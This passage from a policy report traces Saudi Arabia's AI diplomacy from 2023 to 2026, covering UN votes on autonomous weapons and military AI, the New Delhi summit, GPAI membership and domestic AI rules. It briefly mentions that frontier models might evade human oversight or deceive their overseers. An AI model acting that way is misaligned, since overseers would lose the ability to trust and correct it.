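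The Assembly President submitted this draft too, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 (2025), the bloc of developing countries that includes Saudi Arabia, and thanked the negotiators for their work in a "complex and evolving" process. This supportive statement was made on Saudi Arabia's behalf as a member of the group, but it is weak evidence of the Kingdom's own priorities. It is not established whether a Saudi delegate also spoke.

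### Abstentions on autonomous weapons and military AI

The summit declarations do not cover military AI, which the Assembly addresses in separate resolutions. One series concerns lethal autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Austria led the first text, and the First Committee approved it on 1 November 2023, the day Saudi Arabia endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Saudi Arabia was one of 8 states that abstained, with 164 in favour and 5 against, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

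The full General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241 on lethal autonomous weapons systems on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2023). In it, states stressed the urgent need to address the problems these weapons raise and asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report, but they did not call for a ban. Saudi Arabia abstained again, as did China, Iran, Israel, Syria, Türkiye and the UAE, among others (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

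The Assembly went further in 2024 with resolution 79/62, in which it warned of an arms race, a lower threshold for escalation, and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. According to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, it also reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. The resolution also provided for talks in New York open to all states, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The Assembly adopted it on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

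The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows that Saudi Arabia was not following an Arab position. Of the 21 Arab League states with a vote, 19 voted yes and the other two, Saudi Arabia and Syria, abstained. The other five Gulf monarchies all voted yes.

In 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea started a second series of resolutions, on military AI more broadly, which can include software that advises commanders or analyses intelligence. States agreed to cooperate voluntarily and share good practice with developing countries. They also asked the Secretary-General for a report on views and proposals, with a focus on matters other than autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's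 disarmament office (UNODA), describes the 2024 resolution as the Assembly's first on the subject.

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) lists the abstainers as Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia. China, India, Israel and the United States all voted for the resolution. Its text seems to contain little that would constrain a Saudi commander.

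Saudi Arabia abstained again on both subjects when the Assembly voted on them on 1 December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Resolution 80/57, on autonomous weapons, passed by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions. Resolution 80/58, on military AI, passed by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions and set up informal exchanges in Geneva. The United States switched from voting yes to voting no on both subjects. No other Arab state voted against or abstained on either resolution.

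Only Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained in all five votes. This doesn't show that they coordinated or had the same reasons. Iran explained its votes in the First Committee in 2024 and 2025, while Saudi Arabia explained none of its own.

On the same day, the Assembly adopted a new text on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It demanded that humans keep control and oversight of these systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The vote was much more divided, at 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions. Saudi Arabia was not among the nine opponents, which included France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Nations summary does not name the states that voted yes or abstained.

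### The treaty question

The votes on autonomous weapons reflect a dispute over whether a binding treaty is needed. Human Rights Watch counted more than 100 countries that considered a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions necessary. Supporters argue that general legal principles leave too much room for interpretation, so an army can claim to obey the law while handing more and more of the decision to kill to a machine. A treaty could define which systems are unacceptable and how much human control the rest require. Supporters also want limits in place before such weapons become cheap and widespread.

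Opponents reply that the law of war already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether a person or a machine chooses the target. They add that states still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The strongest military powers might also stay outside a treaty, which would then mainly restrain countries that were less likely to build the weapons.

Neither Saudi Arabia nor the Arab Group took up any of these arguments in explanations of vote on these texts in 2024 or 2025. Neither appears in the relevant entries in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, or in its 2025 list. The Arab Group did explain its position on other texts in both years, including on nuclear disarmament. Egypt spoke on its own behalf on autonomous weapons in 2024 and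 on military AI in both years. Saudi Arabia may have set out its views elsewhere, for example in the Geneva talks on conventional weapons.

Saudi Arabia may have abstained because it prefers those Geneva talks, which work by consensus and give every participant a veto. That would fit the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, because the resolution opened a second track in New York. It fits the 2025 votes less well, because the Assembly urged the parties to the Geneva talks in resolution 80/57 to finish their draft elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", and chose Geneva for the exchanges on military AI in 80/58. A broader wish to avoid commitments on military technology would fit all five votes, but no Saudi explanation confirms it.

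### Saudi Arabia and the UAE compared

The UAE supported the American text on civilian AI slightly earlier than Saudi Arabia, as one of its original 55 sponsors, and joined the Chinese text at the same stage. The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, sat on the High-level Advisory Body. The two countries differed more on weapons. Both abstained on autonomous weapons in 2023, but in 2024 the UAE voted yes while Saudi Arabia abstained again. The UAE did not vote on military AI that December, but this was probably an absence rather than a protest, since the vote was on Christmas Eve and 26 other states did not vote either. In 2025 the UAE neither opposed nor abstained on either subject, so it either voted yes or was absent.

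In the table below, totals give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Resolution | Date | Subject | Result | Saudi position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 78/241 | 22 December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152–4–11 | Abstained |
| 78/265 | 21 March 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Consensus | Co-sponsored; any speech not established |
| 78/311 | 1 July 2024 | AI capacity-building | Consensus | Co-sponsored; any speech not established |
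| 79/1 | 22 September 2024 | Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact | Consensus | Joined consensus; any statement or reservation not established |
| 79/62 | 2 December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | Abstained; no explanation of vote |
| 79/239 | 24 December 2024 | Military AI | 159–2–5 | Abstained; no explanation of vote |
| 79/325 | 26 August 2025 | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Consensus | Joined consensus; any national statement not established |
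| 80/57 | 1 December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Abstained; no explanation of vote |
| 80/58 | 1 December 2025 | Military AI | 167–5–5 | Abstained; no explanation of vote |
| Draft A/C.1/80/L.56 | 1 December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Did not vote against; otherwise not established |

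## New Delhi, Geneva, Riyadh and New York: Saudi AI diplomacy in 2026

The fourth summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi in February 2026. This time Saudi Arabia is on the published list of endorsers. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Five of the countries are Arab: Egypt, Morocco, Oman, Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

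Six countries that had backed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, including Saudi Arabia, were missing from the Paris list. All of them except Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi declaration, most likely because it contained very little to object to.

### The New Delhi declaration

The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration. In the section "Secure and Trusted AI", the participants say that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. They also recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks "that enable innovation", but don't say what AI systems need to be secure against. In Paris, governments had at least praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits in their short paragraph on safety, but in New Delhi they mentioned neither summit.

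The rest of the declaration concerns access to AI, economic growth, science, skills and energy use. The participants mostly "take note of" projects, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without supporting them. The projects are all optional, so endorsing the declaration does not oblige a country to use them or add to them. One of them, the Trusted AI Commons, could help with safety, because it is meant to collect tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can adapt, which might be useful to a government without its own testing laboratory.

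India published the declaration on 21 February, a day late, to give more countries time to sign. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, called it "another round of generic voluntary promises", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). She took the American signature as a sign that the industry approved of it. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, had said the day before, "We totally reject global governance of AI", which fits her reading. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential", and wanted governments to build binding law on them.

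Russell's defence is more convincing for a country making its first promise about AI than for Saudi Arabia, which had already accepted that frontier models might cause a catastrophe and that some might evade human oversight. The New Delhi declaration added nothing to those acknowledgements, but it did not withdraw them either, since endorsing a new declaration does not cancel earlier ones.

Alghamdi led the Saudi delegation and spoke at a ministerial session on 19 February. According to Arab News' *SDAIA president says Saudi Arabia is building an integrated AI ecosystem* (2026), he described a strategy with three pillars: training people to work with AI, building infrastructure so that every sector could adopt it, and governing it through "a national framework aligned with international standards". He said this governance would make AI "responsible and measurable", but the article does not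 mention what SDAIA would measure.

### Joining the Global Partnership on AI

Alghamdi also announced in New Delhi that Saudi Arabia had joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). The group of more than 40 governments began in the G7 and now works through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Saudi Arabia is GPAI's first Arab member, according to Saudi Gazette (2026), and SDAIA represents the country there. SDAIA had presented its work at GPAI's plenary meeting in Paris the previous November, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Affirms Commitment to Ethical and Responsible AI Development*.

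GPAI expects its members to support the OECD's AI principles, a non-binding recommendation from 2019. Supporting them was a small step for Saudi Arabia, which as G20 president in 2020 had reaffirmed the G20's AI principles, themselves based on the OECD's. The Saudi announcement mentions no duty to test models, report incidents or change domestic law. It focuses on what the Kingdom would gain, including foreign investment and influence over standards.

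In the announcement, Alghamdi said the partnership aimed to extend AI risk monitoring to the Middle East. This is a plan, and the most likely means is the Arabic-language observatory of AI policies and incidents that he had presented in Paris a year earlier. Saudi Gazette does not report how many incidents from the region have been recorded, who checks the reports, or whether the observatory accepts reports about government systems. Readers would need this information to judge whether monitoring has grown. Reports about government systems matter because SDAIA itself runs much of the Saudi government's technology.

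The other claim is that Saudi Arabia ranks third globally in contributions to the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, with "over 60 policies". Alghamdi had made much the same claim in Paris. The ranking may well be correct, but both times it came from the Saudi side. According to the announcement, Saudi Arabia "submitted" the policies, so the total depends partly on how diligently officials send them in. If correct, the figure is decent evidence that SDAIA takes the OECD seriously.

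Joining GPAI may matter more than endorsing the declaration, because GPAI members keep meeting after a summit ends. SDAIA officials will regularly meet colleagues from countries that do test frontier models.

### Speaking for the Arab Group in New York

In June the General Assembly held a discussion with the co-chairs of the Scientific Panel, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Abdulaziz Alwasil, Saudi Arabia's permanent representative in New York, spoke for the Arab Group. He welcomed the panel's creation and said member states should have "a central role in any future AI governance arrangements or mechanisms", according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, on Behalf of the Arab Group, Stresses Shared International Responsibility*. He added that each country should keep its "sovereign right" to set national AI policy according to its own needs and priorities.

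The demand for a central role for governments concerns who would run any new mechanisms and does not rule them out. The obvious rivals for that role are the companies that build the models, UN officials and independent experts such as the panel's members. An Arab government might reasonably worry that a few American companies and their scientific advisers would write the rules for everyone else. But if states insist on control at every stage, independent oversight becomes difficult, because an inspector who needs each government's consent can inspect little.

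The sovereignty clause is in some tension with the severe risks that Saudi Arabia acknowledged in Seoul. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, one country's lax rules endanger its neighbours, and letting each country set policy by its own priorities does not solve that problem. National discretion is sensible for most other uses of AI, such as those in schools, hospitals and welfare offices. The accounts of the speech do not show whether the Arab Group would treat frontier models differently.

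Alwasil asked for ethical frameworks based on transparency, reliability and accountability that would protect privacy and human rights while "taking into consideration cultural specificities and societal values". Such a clause can protect languages and traditions that developers in California overlook. Governments can also use it to qualify the human rights named just before it, and the reported wording does not rule this out. According to Okaz, which gives the fullest account, Alwasil also asked for technology transfer, support for research, and help for young people, women and entrepreneurs.

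The risks Alwasil named were misinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks, all of which involve a person misusing a tool that works as intended. Neither account reports him mentioning loss of control, the other route to serious harm in the Bletchley Declaration. The subject had already appeared in the Saudi press, where Alriyadh Daily's article on the 2026 International AI Safety Report mentioned research to keep AI systems "under effective human oversight". Bengio, who led that report, was one of the two people Alwasil was addressing.

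The omission may have an innocent explanation. The Arab League has 22 members, and a group statement tends to contain only what all of them will accept. Both accounts are also summaries and may have left details out. The UAE's delegate endorsed the Saudi-delivered statement and then listed the UAE's own priorities for the coming Global Dialogue, including how to "improve safety and responsible use of AI", according to the UAE Mission to the UN. The delegate also asked whether the panel would cover data centres' use of energy and water.

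The UAE's delegate praised an Emirati member of the panel, Tuka AlHanai. It is unclear whether the panel has a Saudi member, or how Saudi Arabia voted when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, who sat on the earlier advisory body and seems the natural candidate, does not appear to be a member. When MCIT announced that she would travel to Geneva with the Saudi delegation in July, it identified her by her seat on the earlier body rather than on the new panel.

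Alwasil returned to misuse on 30 June, when he co-chaired a General Assembly session on building countries' capacity to counter it. He called for more cooperation, shared expertise and investment to stop terrorist groups exploiting new technologies, according to Arab News' *Saudi envoy calls for stronger global cooperation against terrorist misuse of AI* (2026). This was the closest Saudi diplomats came in 2026 to the Seoul statement's warning that AI might help non-state groups acquire chemical or biological weapons. The Kingdom seems more comfortable discussing AI risk as part of a long-standing security concern, such as terrorism.

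### Access to AI as a human right

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July. Secretary-General António Guterres warned there that the rapid deployment of AI amounted to an uncontrolled "experiment" on the world's societies "without a plan, and without consent", and repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *Guterres calls for ban on ‘killer robots’* (2026).

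Speaking for Saudi Arabia, Alswaha said that advanced capabilities, data centres and the most powerful models were concentrated in a few countries, and that the world had a shared responsibility not to leave the rest behind. Okaz reported that he proposed that governments move on from discussing internet access as a human right and make access to AI one. The English account from the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology uses the term "frontier AI models", the subject of the Bletchley Declaration. Alswaha was concerned that most countries did not have such models, while governments at Bletchley had worried about what the models might do.

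Both concerns can be valid, and the second is common among developing countries, but they conflict when a model is dangerous. If access to AI is a right, someone has to decide whether it covers the most capable systems, and whether a developer may refuse to supply a model that could help build a weapon. Someone must also have a duty to provide that access, and it is unclear from accounts of the speech who that would be. The proposal raises few safety problems if it is read modestly, as a call for cheaper services and models that work well in more languages. Alswaha did commit the Kingdom to developing language models for a broad share of the world's population.

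Saudi Arabia also has a commercial interest in this argument. Alswaha presented the Kingdom as a link between East and West and between North and South, citing its location, digital infrastructure and "global leadership in energy". A country that wants to host data centres for other people's AI gains customers if more of the world gets access to AI. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it helps explain why the minister responsible for the digital economy made it.

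Alghamdi attended the speech and held meetings in Geneva with the head of the International Labour Organization, a World Bank vice president and the German digital minister. They discussed risks to societies and labour markets. He also described Saudi efforts on "governance frameworks, risk management tools, maturity assessments, and accountability mechanisms", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA President Highlights Saudi Leadership in Responsible AI Governance During Geneva Meetings*. These are all methods for organisations that adopt AI. A maturity assessment, for instance, usually grades how ready an organisation is to use AI and reveals little about what the model it has bought might be able to do.

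### The UNESCO forum in Riyadh

At the Geneva meetings, Alghamdi invited officials to Riyadh, where SDAIA hosted the fourth UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from 14 to 17 September. SDAIA's partners were UNESCO and ICAIRE, the Riyadh ethics centre whose board Alghamdi chairs. The forum was part of what the Saudi government called its Year of Artificial Intelligence.

Alghamdi told the opening ceremony that countries should work together and "turn shared principles into action" (Hassan, 2026, *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*). The same call could fairly be applied to Saudi Arabia, which by then had endorsed or issued principles at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi, in the Riyadh Charter and in the Riyadh Declaration. SDAIA took a step in that direction the same month by issuing its National AI Risk Management Framework. It is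 unclear whether the forum agreed an outcome text.

The day after the forum closed, ICAIRE said that Saudi Arabia now works to make sure people use AI responsibly as well as developing it, according to Hassan (2026) in *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing*. Hosting the forum shows that UNESCO regards Riyadh as an acceptable partner on AI ethics, but it shows little about Saudi policy. ICAIRE is not well placed to judge that policy because it is so close to SDAIA.

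### The Security Council and the call for a framework

The Saudi statement closest to the concerns of the safety summits came on 25 November, when Fares Al-Otaibi, the acting head of the Saudi mission in New York, spoke in a Security Council debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. According to Obaid (2026), in *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN*, he called for human oversight to remain a fundamental principle in the use of AI. He also wanted precautionary measures and clear disclosure of AI systems' capabilities, limits and risks, and said that advances in military technology must comply with international law and protect civilians.

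Disclosure of capabilities and limits is close to what the Bletchley governments had asked of frontier developers. Leading AI companies already publish some of this when they release a model. It is unclear from the press accounts who would have to disclose, to whom, or whether the duty would cover armies. Asking armies to disclose this would be striking for a government that had abstained in all five Assembly votes on autonomous weapons and military AI between 2023 and 2025.

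The accounts also differ on his central principle. Obaid wrote of human "oversight", whereas Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Stresses Human Responsibility in AI Use* put "human responsibility" first. The difference is important for weapons because oversight means that a person can step in before a machine acts, while responsibility can be satisfied afterwards by holding a commander to account for a strike that no one reviewed. Al-Otaibi may have called for both.

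Guterres was blunter when he addressed the same debate a day earlier. He said humans must always keep control over life-and-death decisions and asked governments to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Supporters and opponents of a treaty can both accept the reported Saudi position that new military technology must comply with international law. The 2026 votes on military AI would be a better guide to Saudi Arabia's position than the speech, but it is unclear how the country voted.

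That same week, on 23 November, Guterres had also urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He was speaking at the end of a separate Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, where he also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that countries begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Speaking to the Security Council, he also called for common baselines for frontier systems and accountability for the companies that build them.

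Al-Otaibi's speech two days later is the closest to a Saudi reply. He agreed with Guterres in general terms on transparency and human oversight, but the press accounts do not show him addressing the framework, the deadline or the testing regime. The Arab Group's June statement is a better guide to what Saudi Arabia would probably ask for in a negotiation: a framework run by governments, with each keeping wide freedom over its own policy. Common baselines could fairly easily survive government control of the framework. They would be harder to keep if each government had that much freedom, because countries could adjust them to their own priorities until they were no longer common.

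### Follow-through at home

At Seoul, Saudi Arabia had recognised a role in managing the risks of frontier models used on its territory, including those built abroad. It is unclear whether any Saudi body tests such models. The Kingdom is not in the international network of safety institutes, but SDAIA or a university could run tests without joining. If one does, it could easily prove it by publishing its methods and a few results.

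SDAIA's risk framework of September 2026 is the closest domestic match to the Seoul commitment. How much it helps with frontier models depends on what the agencies and companies using it can find out about those models. A ministry that buys access to an American model can check whether the model gives wrong answers or leaks personal data. The ministry would struggle to find out whether the model deceives its overseers, because that takes specialist tests and often more access than customers get, so it would have to rely on the developer or a foreign institute.

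Saudi Arabia has binding law that affects AI. The Personal Data Protection Law, which SDAIA enforces, covers personal data generally, including in AI systems. In Seoul, Alghamdi had asked for firm rules on privacy. It is less clear whether the Kingdom has binding rules written for AI models themselves. In November 2026 it issued principles for the use of AI in the media, which call for disclosure of synthetic content, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia sets out AI principles for media* (2026). These principles address the deepfakes and misinformation that Alwasil had raised in New York five months earlier.
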